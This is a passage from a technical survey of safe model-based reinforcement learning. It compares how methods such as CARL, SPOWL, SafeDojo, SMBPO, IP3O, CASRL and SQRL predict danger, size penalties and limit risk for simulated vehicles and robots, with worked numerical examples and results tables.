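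The same thing happens to the danger probability. If two in five practice cars touch the edge after a manoeuvre, each network learns to output 0.4. There are then no "unsafe" votes, so a real 40% risk counts as zero. This is the earlier case of five networks at 0.4, and pooled data can produce it even when nothing is wrong with the training.

### Why it matters whether a particle keeps one network

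Whether the variation is within the bell curves or between the networks makes little difference to a one-step forecast, since the particles spread out either way. The difference can be large over a whole plan, because a car responds to the wheel in the same way for the entire episode. A particle instead draws new noise at each of the 25 steps, as if the car were different each time.

In the invented case, the real cars end up 50 cm or 100 cm to the side after 25 steps. The particles end up around 75 cm to the side, with a standard deviation of 5 cm, because their random draws mostly cancel out. If the edge of the road is at 90 cm, half of the real cars cross it but only about one particle in 700 does, so a planner with 20 particles would nearly always classify the manoeuvre as safe.

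Now suppose the networks disagree, with two of the five predicting 4 cm and the other three 2 cm. Chua and colleagues describe two ways to run the particles. In TS∞, each particle keeps the same network to the end of the plan, so eight of the 20 particles finish at 100 cm and the planner detects the danger. In TS1, each particle draws a new network at every step. The disagreement then averages out just as the noise did, the particles gather around 70 cm, and the planner misses the danger. TS∞ is the natural choice when something hidden stays fixed, but it preserves only the variation that shows up as disagreement between the networks. Zhang and colleagues do not say which of the two CARL uses.

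Chua and colleagues found that the method of running particles had only a minor effect on performance compared with the choice of model. But they trained and tested in one environment at a time, so no hidden property stayed fixed within an episode and changed between episodes. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning by Integrating Dropout Uncertainty* (2023) points out that PETS does not use the distinction when it scores a plan, since it averages over all particles and networks.

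The invented case exaggerates the problem. In the driving task, the state includes the car's velocity and steering angle, so a particle that has started to turn sharply tends to keep turning. Replanning also helps because the agent may notice the approaching edge while it still has room to turn, but each new plan repeats the same error about what the car will do next.

Outside the practice range, the curves and the disagreement between networks may give no warning, because the inputs can look familiar, as with the wide car whose source labels are all "safe". A car that moves 5 cm per step passes through the same positions with the same steering commands as the practice cars, so all five networks predict 3 cm, give or take 1 cm. After 25 steps the car is 125 cm to the side, ten standard deviations from the forecast of 75 cm.

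One remedy is to represent the environment's unknown properties with a separate variable. *Efficient transfer learning and online adaptation with latent variable models* (2018) learns such a variable and uses an ensemble only for the remaining uncertainty about the dynamics. A planner could then hold the variable fixed throughout each simulated future.

### CARL's check on car trajectories

Zhang and colleagues tested whether the model's predictions cover different cars. For one action sequence in the driving task, they plotted the trajectories the model predicted at several stages of pretraining, along with the true trajectories of cars of various widths that executed the same actions. The predicted trajectories matched the spread of the true ones more closely as pretraining went on. The researchers conclude that the model captures the epistemic uncertainty that comes from car width.

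The plots suggest that the spread in this task was not as badly wrong as in the invented case, but they are the only direct evidence of this kind in the paper. Zhang and colleagues compare the curves by eye, for one action sequence. They do not list the cars' widths, so it isn't clear whether any car was wider than those the agent had practised with. The plots also show only the total spread of the particles, so readers can't tell noise from disagreement between the networks. Colouring the trajectories by network would have distinguished the two.

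The ball task gives another reason to doubt how much the motion forecasts contribute. Its networks predict single values instead of bell curves, so with enough data each would predict something like the average ball, and the forecast would lose most of the variation between balls. CARL with the danger predictor still dropped fewer balls than the ordinary planner at every target size. The practice balls were nearly identical, so there was little variation to lose, but the result suggests that learning to predict which movements end in a drop can help even when the model represents hardly any uncertainty about the ball.

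### World models that predict cost

More recent systems often use a world model, a dynamics model that predicts either a compressed representation of the agent's observations or future video frames, instead of a short list of positions and speeds. Two examples from 2025 and 2026 learn to predict both motion and danger. Neither varies a hidden parameter, so they provide little evidence about pooled data, but they show how the other parts of the design have developed.

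*Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (Latyshev, Gorbov and Panov, 2025) presents SPOWL, which, like CARL, trains its predictors together with a summed loss. Besides motion and reward, SPOWL predicts the immediate cost of a step (its measure of safety violations) and the long-run cost that follows, using an ensemble for each. It plans only three steps ahead and uses the long-run estimate for costs beyond that. Planning on immediate costs alone would need a very strict limit, because allowing one violation in each three-step plan could lead to about 70 in a 200-step episode.

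Alongside its planner, SPOWL trains a cautious policy and uses it as a fallback in two places. During planning, it keeps a candidate action sequence only if the predicted reward is at least the average for the policy's sequences and the predicted cost is at most their average. If no candidate passes, the planner continues with the policy's sequences. Before acting, SPOWL executes the planned action only if its estimated reward and cost are both at least as good as those of the policy's action. On the tasks where Latyshev and colleagues measured this, more than 60% of the actions came from the planner.

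The researchers tested SPOWL on seven tasks from SafetyGymnasium, a benchmark in which simulated robots reach goals, push objects or press buttons among hazards. SPOWL builds on TD-MPC2, a model-based method that ignores safety. SafeDreamer is an earlier safe world-model method. The table covers four representative tasks, and each cell shows the reward and then the cost per episode after five million training steps.

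| Task | SPOWL | TD-MPC2 | SafeDreamer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, reach goals | 26.9 / 1.5 | 27.5 / 52.3 | 12.0 / 10.3 |
| Point robot, press buttons | 10.0 / 5.4 | 33.4 / 103.3 | 0.1 / 0.3 |
| Car, reach goals | 31.3 / 1.0 | 34.8 / 51.2 | 6.6 / 0 |
| Ant, reach goals | 38.9 / 2.0 | 61.0 / 70.9 | 0.2 / 0 |

SPOWL gave up little reward on two of these tasks and a lot on the other two. SafeDreamer's scores of zero are less impressive than they look, because an agent that hardly moves hits very little. SafeDreamer could not start collecting data on the Ant task because it needs episodes longer than 16 steps and some ended sooner.

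The figures are for the finished agents. During training, SPOWL's average cost per step was between 0.010 and 0.029, depending on the task. Over five million steps, that totals roughly 50,000 to 145,000, all of it incurred in the environment where the agent was to work. Latyshev and colleagues call early violations a notable limitation. They also report that the model learned costs slowly because unsafe steps were much rarer than safe ones, which made its early cost predictions too optimistic. CARL's source environments are meant to be where these early failures happen instead.

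Latyshev and colleagues tried several ways to combine the ensemble's long-run cost estimates into a target for further training. Taking the lowest estimate led to dangerous violations, and taking the highest inflated the costs and degraded the policy. Taking the average worked best, and a single network did worse than an ensemble. These results don't show whether CARL should use means or votes, because SPOWL combines amounts of cost, while CARL combines probabilities of failure.

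They describe the fallback policy as unaffected by the world model's uncertainty, which seems too strong. The policy learns from the model's cost estimates and acts on its compressed states, and the same estimates determine whether the policy or the planner is used. If the ensemble's members agree on a wrong prediction, as they might in an unfamiliar car, the comparison between policy and planner can be wrong too.

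*SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Its world model generates video of what would happen if the robot carried out a proposed block of eight movements. A small network, the safety head, predicts the probability of contact with an obstacle at each step. SafeDojo uses the generated video to train the robot's policy, whereas CARL uses its model to plan while it acts.

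The division of data resembles CARL's. For each of four groups of simulated tasks, the training set contains 1,500 trajectories, half of them with collisions. For the real robot, the researchers added only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task, so all the unsafe examples came from simulation.

On held-out data, the safety head's AUC was between 91% and 97%. AUC is the probability that the head scores a randomly chosen step with contact higher than a randomly chosen step without. It measures only ranking, so a predicted 0.4 does not necessarily mean a 40% chance of contact. On one task, removing the safety head lowered the rate of safe success (finishing without touching an obstacle) from 48% to 38%.

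SafeDojo averaged 53.25% safe success on obstacle layouts like those in training, against 45.00% for SafeVLA, the best competing method. Its lead nearly disappeared on layouts that the systems had not trained on, with obstacles along the robot's path, where SafeDojo averaged 49.62% and SafeVLA 49.50%. On a real arm, SafeDojo had the highest average of the systems, with 70% safe success over five tasks, though the researchers caution that they ran few trials.

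SafeDojo measures a trajectory's danger as the mean of its 16 highest contact probabilities, with a limit of 0.2. Unlike CARL's sum, this mean cannot exceed 1, however long the plan is. However, a trajectory with brief contact can stay within the limit and still fail the test of safe success. For example, three steps of certain contact in an otherwise safe trajectory give 3/16, or about 0.19.

SafeDojo has no ensemble and no rule for detecting when its world model is unreliable. The researchers sometimes froze the input video during training so that the model would learn to continue from degraded frames and better tolerate its own errors. The safety head receives the current state and the proposed movements, but no predicted future states. In a test on one task, adding the predicted states raised safe success from 48% to 50% but lowered overall success from 60% to 58%, and using the predicted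 states alone cut safe success to 36%. The researchers suspect that accumulated prediction errors make those states noisy, and they list errors over long simulated sequences among the system's limitations.

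## Putting safety into the reward

CARL's planner ranks action sequences by a single score, so a forecast of danger affects the agent's behaviour only if it changes that score. In the source environments, the score is the mean predicted reward. For the target environment, a designer can keep the task's reward and rank plans by their worst outcomes, as the CARL (Reward) variant does, or subtract a fixed penalty from the reward whenever the agent reaches an unsafe state. CARL (State) instead subtracts a penalty based on the danger predictor's forecasts.

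### Scoring a plan by its worst outcomes

CARL (Reward) simulates the same particles as PETS but ignores the best κ per cent of them:

$$R_{\kappa}(A) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i:\; r^i \le v_{100-\kappa}(r)} r^i.$$

The symbols mean the same as in the PETS score, and the new one, $v_k(r)$, is the $k$-th percentile of the particles' rewards. With κ = 0, the score includes every particle and equals the PETS mean. Zhang and colleagues chose κ = 50 as a rule of thumb, so the score includes only the half of the particles with the lowest rewards.

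The formula sums over only the worst particles but divides by the total number of particles, $N$. With κ = 50, the score is therefore half the mean of the worst half. The ranking of plans stays the same because the formula halves every plan's score. The mean of the worst share is the tail average, or conditional value at risk (CVaR). CVaR comes from finance, where it measures a portfolio's expected return in its worst cases.

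Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car approaches a corner and the planner simulates a tight turn and a wide turn with ten particles each. The tight turn earns 100 in eight particles, but in the other two the car clips the kerb, loses time and earns 20. The wide turn earns 75 in all ten. PETS chooses the tight turn because its mean is 84. A planner with κ = 50 averages only the five worst outcomes, which for the tight turn are two 20s and three 100s. Their mean is 68, so this planner chooses the wide turn.

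Taken literally, the formula would keep all ten particles of the tight turn, because the 50th percentile of their rewards is 100 and no reward exceeds it. This probably matters little in practice because simulated rewards seldom tie exactly, but an implementation can avoid the problem by sorting the particles by reward and keeping a fixed number.

In this example, κ = 50 has the same effect as counting each clipped kerb twice. If a share $p$ of the particles clips the kerb, and $p$ is at most a half, the mean is $100 - 80p$ and the tail average is $100 - 160p$. PETS gives up the tight turn when the risk exceeds 31%, and the cautious planner gives it up above 16%, so even the cautious planner takes the turn if the car clips the kerb one time in ten. Raising κ to 90 would lower the cautious planner's threshold to about 3%, but the tail average would then use only two of the 20 particles, so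 the score would be noisy.

The tail average also penalises variation unrelated to danger. A plan that earns 60 or 100 with equal probability, and is safe either way, has a mean of 80 but a tail average of 60, so the agent ranks it below a plan that always earns 75. In an unfamiliar environment, many harmless actions have uncertain rewards, and an agent that avoids them all may learn slowly.

### When the reward leaves out the danger

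If the reward doesn't penalise hitting the kerb, the tight turn earns 100 in all ten particles. The mean and the average of the worst five are then both 100, so the planner takes the tight turn at every caution level, even though its model still predicts that two particles hit the kerb.

How much a failure lowers the reward depends on the task. In CARL's driving task, the reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal, with a bonus of 100 for arriving. A car stuck against a wall stays far from the goal, so Zhang and colleagues expect the reward alone to discourage such crashes in many cases. A car that brushes the edge and carries on may lose little reward. In the ball task, the reward includes a large deduction for dropping a ball, so even the version without safety labels relies on a hand-written penalty. On the half-cheetah, pessimism about reward was not enough to keep the robot's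 head off the floor.

Standard rewards can also contain a safety signal that is easy to overlook. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) trained four simulated robots. For three of them, the usual reward includes an "alive bonus", a constant that the robot collects at every step until it falls. With a discount factor of 0.99, a robot that falls loses future bonuses worth up to 100 times that constant. They removed the bonus so that the task reward would not implicitly encode safety. Otherwise, an agent might seem to have learned caution from the task alone when it was responding to the loss of the bonus, which acts as a penalty for falling.

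### How large a penalty has to be

If the reward leaves out the danger, the designer can add a penalty but must choose its size. Thomas and colleagues work out a size that is sufficient under certain assumptions. A car going too fast to stop before it hits a pedestrian, for example, is in what they call an irrecoverable state. This is much the same idea as the "safe-yet-infeasible" states in the PROCO paper. Thomas and colleagues assume that a violation follows an irrecoverable state within at most $H^*$ steps. For the car, the time it needs to stop completely limits how far ahead the agent has to look.

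In the modified decision process, an agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of $-C$ at every step. The argument compares the best case for an unsafe action with the worst case for a safe one.

1. An agent that takes an unsafe action earns at most the highest reward, $r_{\max}$, for $H^*$ steps and then $-C$ for ever. Its discounted total is at most $\big(r_{\max}(1-\gamma^{H^*}) - C\gamma^{H^*}\big)/(1-\gamma)$.
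2. An agent that takes a safe action can stay safe for ever, and earns at least the lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, at each step. Its total is at least $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$.
3. The safe action is certain to be better if the total in step 1 is below the total in step 2, which rearranges to

$$C > \frac{r_{\max}-r_{\min}}{\gamma^{H^*}} - r_{\max}.$$

If failure comes long after the agent has lost control, the agent can collect a lot of reward in the meantime, and discounting reduces the penalty's weight. The table gives the condition for γ = 0.99. The figures in brackets are the equivalent one-time penalty at the moment of failure, $C/(1-\gamma)$, if the episode then ends.

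| Reward at each step | Failure 10 steps after losing control | Failure 100 steps after losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 1 | 0.11 (11) | 1.73 (173) |
| Between −1 and 0 | 1.11 (111) | 2.73 (273) |

With rewards between 0 and 1, the longer delay requires a penalty about 16 times as large. The penalties are larger in the second row because a failure that ends the episode also ends the losses, and the penalty has to outweigh that benefit too. A reward based on distance from the goal, like the one in CARL's driving task, is negative at most steps.

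The condition is sufficient but not necessary. It covers the worst case, in which a reckless agent earns the highest possible reward until it crashes and a careful one earns the lowest possible reward forever, so a much smaller penalty may work on a real task.

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove a similar result by a different method. They show that some finite penalty always makes the best controller for the penalised reward both safe and optimal for the original constrained task. Any larger penalty also works, so in theory a designer can choose a very large one. In practice, they warn, this can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, so the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best, though it is often impossible to compute. During training, *ROSARL* (2023) estimates the smallest penalty at which an optimal policy minimises the probability of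 reaching an unsafe state.

The analyses by Thomas and by Massiani and their colleagues both assume that an action always has the same result in the same state. Thomas and colleagues sketch an extension to random dynamics in an appendix, but the algebra does not work. They call an action irrecoverable if the chance of eventual failure is at least $p$ whatever the agent does next, and the chance of failure within $H$ steps is at least $q$. To isolate the penalty $C$, they divide an inequality by $q\gamma^{H} - p$ as if it were positive. But they also note that $q$ cannot exceed $p$, so this quantity is negative and dividing by it reverses the inequality. With rewards between 0 and 1, no positive penalty satisfies the original inequality, because the "safe" action can also fail, with a probability of almost $p$, and raising the penalty lowers the value of both actions. A large penalty may still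 work well when outcomes are random, but this argument does not prove it.

### Taking the penalty to a new environment

A penalty that is large enough in the source environments may be too small in the target. Suppose failure in the sources comes within ten steps of losing control, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the designer sets $C$ to 0.2, nearly twice what the condition requires. This penalty is large enough for delays of up to 18 steps. If the delay in the target is 100 steps, a plan that is certain to fail can have a discounted total penalised reward of up to 56, while a safe plan that earns 0.5 at every step totals 50. An agent that maximises this total can therefore prefer the plan that fails.

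Delays are quite likely to differ in length when the hidden parameter changes. A car with weak brakes passes the point of no return earlier than one with strong brakes. For the same starting tilt, the time a pole takes to fall grows with the square root of its length. The longest target pole in CARL's experiments, at 2.5, would take about 1.8 times as long to fall as a source pole of 0.8.

Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO), the algorithm that Thomas and colleagues built on their analysis, recomputes $C$ after every episode from the highest and lowest rewards so far, and therefore adjusts to a new range of rewards. It does not measure the delay. Thomas and colleagues tried simulated futures of five and ten steps, found ten slightly better, and used ten for every robot. They noted that this length should ideally exceed the unknown $H^*$.

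CARL's planner has a different problem, because it adds up rewards over a fixed number of steps (eight for ball handling, for example) and gives no value to what happens afterwards. If a failure would come after the last planned step, even a large penalty doesn't affect the plan's score. Accounting for later failures would require longer plans, in which errors in the motion forecasts have more time to build up.

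The model may also not predict the failure at all. Thomas and colleagues extend their guarantee to learned models that output a set of possible next states, provided that the set always contains the true one. The agent then judges each action by the worst state in the set. The guarantee covers only situations where some action, judged this way, still looks at least as good as earning the lowest reward forever. The set could consist of the mean prediction of each network in an ensemble, but it misses the true next state if the networks all agree on a wrong prediction, as they may for an unfamiliar car. The version of SMBPO that they tested also departs from the theorem by averaging over the networks, because taking the worst prediction was too conservative and seemed to harm exploration.

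### What happens with small, large and adjustable penalties

SMBPO was tested on the hopper (a one-legged robot), the half-cheetah, the Ant and a humanoid. A violation was a fall or, for the half-cheetah, any contact between its head and the ground. SMBPO earned at least as much reward as several model-free safe methods, with a fraction of their violations. Some of that advantage must come from having a model. The same algorithm without a penalty is a more informative comparison. It learned about as quickly but had more violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed the penalty by hand, larger values reduced violations and slowed learning. Each robot learned in the environment where it would work, so all the violations happened there.

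They also had to tune the rival methods for each robot, and the results suggest that a penalty might transfer poorly. One rival, reward constrained policy optimization, subtracts a weighted estimate of danger from the reward. They chose a weight of 1 for the Ant and 10 for the others, from the options 1, 10, 100 and 1,000. For a method that adjusts its penalty during training, they set a similar parameter to 1,000 for the hopper and half-cheetah and 1 for the Ant and humanoid, the two ends of the range. These robots differ far more than a car and a slightly wider car do, but the spread is large.

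*Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (Yun, Li and Azizan, June 2026) shows what can happen when a penalty is too small. Its agents are given routes that deliberately leave the safe region. A simulated vehicle has to follow a curve that swings 2.5 metres to either side, but its lane extends only 1.8 metres. A quadrotor has to fly a loop that reaches a height of 3.5 metres, above its limit of 3 metres. Two of the baselines are ordinary Soft Actor-Critic agents. For each step that ends outside the safe region, one loses 1 point and the other loses 1,000.

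| Method | Vehicle: safe episodes | Vehicle: sideways error | Quadrotor: safe episodes | Quadrotor: position error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 1 | 1.8% | 0.53 m | 47.3% | 1.00 m |
| Penalty of 1,000 | 100% | 1.11 m | 99.9% | 1.14 m |
| Adaptive penalty (SAC-Lagrangian) | 30.0% | 0.52 m | 58.6% | 1.94 m |
| PS2-RL, the paper's own method | 100% | 0.53 m | 100% | 0.59 m |

The vehicle's reward explains why a penalty of 1 has so little effect. When the route is furthest outside the lane, a vehicle that stays at the lane's edge loses about 7.6 points per step for its sideways error alone. The penalty for leaving the lane is only 1 point, so an agent that maximises reward leaves the lane.

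With the penalty of 1,000, almost every episode was safe, and the quadrotor's worst violation was 4 millimetres. The vehicle's sideways error doubled, while the quadrotor's difference in tracking could be due to chance, given how much the ten training runs varied. Yun and colleagues tested no penalties between 1 and 1,000, so an intermediate one might have kept the vehicle safe with less loss of accuracy. The PS2-RL results show that the vehicle could stay in its lane with about half the error. PS2-RL adjusts each action so that a backup policy can still return the system to a region known to be safe. This requires known equations of motion, which an agent in an unfamiliar environment does not have.

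The adaptive baseline learns the penalty weight λ, raising it when violations exceed a limit and lowering it when they stay below. The designer doesn't have to choose λ, but here the method was far less safe than the fixed penalty of 1,000, and its results varied widely between runs. With a limit of zero violations, λ can't fall, so perhaps training ended before it had risen far enough.

Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, criticise both kinds of adjustment in common use. Methods that learn λ tend to oscillate and are sensitive to their settings, while many penalty methods do nothing until the agent has broken the limit, which makes training unstable near it. Their algorithm, IP3O, gives the agent a small incentive while it is within the limit and changes it smoothly into a penalty. If $x$ is the amount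 by which the estimated cost exceeds the limit, the penalty is proportional to

$$\begin{cases} x & \text{if } x \ge 0,\\ \alpha\,(e^{x/\alpha}-1) & \text{if } x < 0.\end{cases}$$

With α = 1, exceeding the limit by 2 gives a penalty of 2. Staying 0.5 below it gives an incentive of 0.39, and staying 3 below gives 0.95. The incentive never reaches 1, however far below the limit the agent stays. Hazra and colleagues explain this cap using the example of a robot that must reach the other side of a pond. Without an incentive, the robot may take the shortest path along the water's edge. With too large an incentive, it may keep so far from the water that it never arrives.

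In reported experiments on standard benchmarks, IP3O balanced reward and safety better than earlier methods. Its solution provably matches that of the constrained problem if the penalty factor is large enough. The threshold is the value of λ at the optimal solution, which a designer does not know beforehand and can change with the environment. An adaptive method can search for the new value, but if it raises the penalty only after violations, it needs failures in the target environment to find it. IP3O's incentive acts earlier, though the agent still needs a reasonable estimate of its costs in the new environment.

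### The appeal of a single objective, and the objections

The tail average needs no safety labels, which is an advantage on a physical test rig, but somebody still has to write a reward that falls when something goes wrong. In the ball task, a program has to detect the drop before it can deduct anything, and that program could also produce labels. A fixed penalty does need safety labels, and Thomas and colleagues assume that an engineer specifies which states are unsafe.

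A single objective also works with standard algorithms. CARL (Reward) changes only which particles the planner counts, and SMBPO keeps an existing learning algorithm and assigns a low value to unsafe states. These simple methods can still perform well. Massiani and colleagues cite a benchmark in which penalty methods outperformed Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), an algorithm designed for explicit cost limits. In the experiments by Yun and colleagues, the plain penalty of 1,000 also did better than CPO, which was safe in 64% of the vehicle's episodes and 70% of the quadrotor's. But the penalty of 1 did worse than CPO on both tasks, so the comparison depends heavily on the size of the penalty.

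The main objection to a single objective is that enough reward can outweigh the penalty for a crash. For predictable dynamics, the proofs support the reply that a sufficiently large penalty removes this problem, but a designer cannot use them to determine how large the penalty must be in an environment that nobody has measured. A huge penalty chosen as a precaution may produce an agent that learns slowly or tracks its route badly, as in the experiments above. It also does not prevent failures that the model does not predict.

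A single score also makes it hard to see why a plan did badly. A score of 68 could come from a slow, safe turn or from a fast one that sometimes hits the kerb. An operator who will accept one crash in a hundred turns cannot work out the right penalty or caution level from that limit alone, because they also depend on how much reward the risky turn offers. With a planner, the operator can at least change κ or the penalty, and the next plan will reflect the change. A policy trained on a penalised reward, such as SMBPO's, needs further training to adapt to a new penalty.

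## Keeping a separate estimate of danger

An agent can learn danger separately from reward and still trade one against the other when it acts. For example, CARL's danger predictor is trained on safety labels, without the task's reward. But CARL (State) subtracts a penalty for predicted danger from a plan's score, so if the penalty weight is small enough, the agent can still choose a dangerous plan with a high reward. Arguments about safe reinforcement learning often fail to separate how an agent learns about danger from how it uses what it has learned. The same estimate can be a term in the score, a limit that applies regardless of reward, or a trigger for switching to another policy, and these uses can lead to quite different behaviour.

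### Danger as a weighted term

CARL (State) scores an action sequence $A$ as

$$R_{\lambda}(A) = R(A) - \lambda\, g(A).$$

Here $R(A)$ is the mean predicted reward, as in PETS; $g(A)$ is the share of networks that vote "unsafe", summed over the planned steps; and λ is the penalty weight. Unlike CARL (Reward), this method counts all the particles towards $R(A)$, so it doesn't penalise a plan for variable but harmless rewards.

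At the corner where the reward doesn't account for the kerb, the tight turn earns 100 and the wide turn 75. Suppose one of the five networks classifies one step of the tight turn as unsafe. The turn's danger is then 0.2 and its score is 100 − 0.2λ, which equals the wide turn's 75 when λ = 125. The planner therefore takes the tight turn only if λ is below 125, and switches to the wide turn above that.

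Zhang and colleagues set λ to 10,000 times the number of networks, a value they call arbitrarily high. With five networks, λ is 50,000. The votes are divided by the number of networks, so each vote at a given step lowers a plan's score by 10,000 points. They add that this division is unnecessary in practice, and without it each vote lowers the score by 50,000. The rewards are far smaller. Reaching the goal in the driving task earns a bonus of 100, and the half-cheetah earned about 1,400 over a whole episode, while the planner compares only ten steps at a time. So the planner in effect picks the plans with the fewest votes and uses reward only to break ties.

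At this setting, moderate changes to λ make no difference, and the agent's caution depends on β, the probability above which a network's prediction counts as "unsafe". With β at 0.5, a prediction of 0.49 adds no penalty to a plan, while one of 0.51 subtracts 10,000 points. This probably explains why the driving agent often did not turn when Zhang and colleagues lowered β to 0.25. If predictions all around the corner count as unsafe, no reward for turning can offset the penalties. With β at 0.75, the agent hit the road edge most often in wide cars, but it did best in cars and with poles similar to those it had trained on. Setting β to 0.5 gave the best overall results in three of the four tasks, and in the ball task β made little difference.

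### The limit that a fixed weight implies

Zhang and colleagues describe their score as the Lagrangian relaxation of a limit on danger, which replaces the constraint with a weighted penalty. The planner maximises $R(A) - \lambda\,(g(A) - K)$ instead of maximising $R(A)$ subject to $g(A) \le K$. The term $\lambda K$ is the same for every plan, so it doesn't affect the ranking, and dropping it gives CARL's score.

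The claim is correct in one direction. Let $A^*$ be the plan with the highest score, and let $A$ be any plan that is no more dangerous. Then

$$R(A) \;\le\; R(A^*) - \lambda\,\big[g(A^*) - g(A)\big] \;\le\; R(A^*).$$

The first inequality holds because $A^*$ has the highest score, and the second because neither λ nor the bracket is negative. So no plan with danger up to $g(A^*)$ earns more reward than $A^*$, and the planner could have made the same choice under a fixed limit of $K = g(A^*)$. However, this limit depends on the chosen plan, so it isn't known in advance and changes from one situation to the next. With λ = 100, the implied limit at the corner is 0.2. On a straight road where the fastest plan is also safe, it is 0.

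The claim can fail in the other direction, because some limits have no matching λ. Suppose the car can also drive right over the kerb, which earns 130 and gets "unsafe" votes from two networks.

| Plan | Reward | Danger | Score, λ = 100 | Score, λ = 137.5 | Score, λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide turn | 75 | 0 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Tight turn | 100 | 0.2 | 80 | 72.5 | 60 |
| Over the kerb | 130 | 0.4 | 90 | 75 | 50 |

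A designer who accepts a danger of 0.2 wants the tight turn, but no value of λ makes the car take it. The car drives over the kerb when λ is below 137.5 and goes wide when λ is above that.

Adaptive penalty methods adjust λ to reach a chosen limit $K$. CARL keeps λ fixed, so it doesn't steer the agent towards any particular $K$. The appendix also pairs a very large λ with a large $K$. But a large $K$ allows nearly every plan, which corresponds to a λ of 0, while a very large λ implies the lowest limit that any candidate can meet. If every candidate receives some votes, this limit is above zero, and the agent carries out the least dangerous plan it has found, however dangerous that is.

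### Setting the limit directly

A planner can instead discard every plan whose danger exceeds a chosen threshold $K$ and pick the plan with the highest reward from the rest. With $K = 0.1$, it discards the tight turn and takes the wide one, and it would do so even if the tight turn had a reward of a million.

Such a limit also doesn't depend on the units of reward. Suppose the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, so the tight turn earns 1,000 and the wide one 750. The value of λ at which the two turns tie rises from 125 to 1,250. An agent with λ = 200 took the wide turn before the change, but now takes the tight one, which scores 960 against 750. The limit of 0.1 rejects the tight turn in both cases. In practice, designers rescale rewards to make training work better, or give an existing robot a new task with larger bonuses.

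But a designer who limited CARL's danger sum would have to reconsider $K$ when lengthening the plans, because the sum runs over the planned steps and a 50-step plan can receive twice as many votes as a 25-step one. With five networks, the sum also changes only in increments of 0.2, so limits of 0 and 0.19 would reject the same plans.

### CASRL's two checks

CASRL starts with explicit safety limits but ends up using a penalty. Chen and colleagues assume that the safe states are known, so they estimate danger as the share of simulated particles that leave those states. The planner maximises reward subject to three requirements at every step. The action must be allowed, and the chance of an unsafe state must be at most δ under the learned model and also under a prior model. The prior model comes from the practice environment, and the learned model adds a correction based on data from the current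 episode. This correction is unreliable early in adaptation, so the prior model provides a second check.

Solving this problem exactly is intractable, and a standard solver may return no plan at all in the time available. CASRL therefore samples plans and scores them:

1. It simulates each candidate action sequence twice, once with the learned model and once with the prior model alone.
2. At each step it counts the requirements that the plan breaks. In the experiments δ is 0, so one particle outside the safe region is enough.
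3. It subtracts λ from the plan's total reward for each broken requirement.
4. It ranks the plans by the tail average of the result and executes the first action of the best one.

Chen and colleagues set λ to at least the largest absolute reward times the number of steps, so that the penalty for one more violation always outweighs any possible gain in reward. With rewards between 0 and 1 and plans of 20 steps, λ = 20 is enough, because the total rewards of two plans can differ by at most 20. If rewards can also be negative, as they can for the feeding robot, the difference can reach 40. λ must then be doubled, unless it was calculated from the number of steps in a task at least twice as long as the plan.

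Since λ grows with the rewards, multiplying them all by ten leaves the ranking of plans unchanged. The penalty therefore works much like a limit as long as some candidate meets all the requirements. If none does, the planner chooses a plan that breaks few of them. A broken requirement counts against the whole plan, so every particle gets the same deduction, and the tail average makes the agent cautious only about reward.

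The prior check significantly reduced violations, especially early in training, and lowered reward only slightly. However, it can't account for changes since practice. In the prior model for the feeding task, the patient keeps still. Most of the violations that remained after training happened when the patient's head moved quickly towards the robot.

### Looking further ahead with a safety critic

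CASRL plans 20 steps ahead and CARL at most 25. If a car is already going too fast to stop before a wall 40 steps away, neither planner's simulated futures include the crash. A safety critic can warn earlier because it estimates the discounted chance of failure over the whole future. *Recovery RL* trains its critic towards the target

$$Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_t,a_t) = c_t + (1-c_t)\,\gamma_{\text{risk}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\big[Q_{\text{risk}}^{\pi}(s_{t+1},a_{t+1})\big],$$

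where $c_t$ is 1 if state $s_t$ is unsafe and 0 otherwise, and $a_{t+1}$ is the action that the policy $\pi$ takes next.

Suppose a recorded run ends at a wall and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 0.9. The state at the wall has a target of 1, the state before it 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the one before that 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Repeated training passes these values back to earlier states in the records. The critic can then flag a state 40 steps before a crash without simulating those steps, which avoids the errors that build up in a long simulation.

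If $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ is 1, the estimate is the chance of ever failing. If it is below 1, the estimate also depends on how soon the failure would happen, because a crash that is certain to happen in $k$ steps scores $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^k$. With a limit of 0.3, the critic flags an inevitable crash up to 11 steps ahead when $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.9$, and up to 119 steps ahead when $\gamma_{\text{risk}} = 0.99$. A designer therefore has to choose the limit and $\gamma_{\text{risk}}$ together.

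CARL's danger score applies to one specific action sequence, so it needs only an accurate model. A critic looks further ahead, so its estimate also depends on the policy the agent is assumed to follow afterwards, and that assumption comes from the training data. *Learning to be Safe* (Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2020) points out that if some of the data come from an early, nearly random policy, a careful action can look dangerous merely because reckless ones followed it. Its system, SQRL, trains the critic on runs in which the critic already filters the actions. SQRL also favours actions just below the limit, which provide the most information about where the boundary lies.

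To act, SQRL samples several actions from its policy, discards those with an estimated risk above the limit, and chooses among the rest according to the policy's own probabilities. If none passes, it takes the least risky one. The policy's training objective also includes the critic's risk estimate, with an adjustable weight, which teaches the policy to propose fewer actions that the filter rejects.

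In one test, the agent could reach its goal by a narrow bridge between two lava pits or by a longer detour, while random noise disturbed its movements. It crossed the bridge with a limit of 0.2 and took the detour with a limit of 0.05. A simulated four-legged robot learning to run faster fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with an unconstrained agent. When a robotic hand had to rotate a cube, SQRL dropped it least often of all the methods, but it was overly cautious and performed worse than the unconstrained agent.

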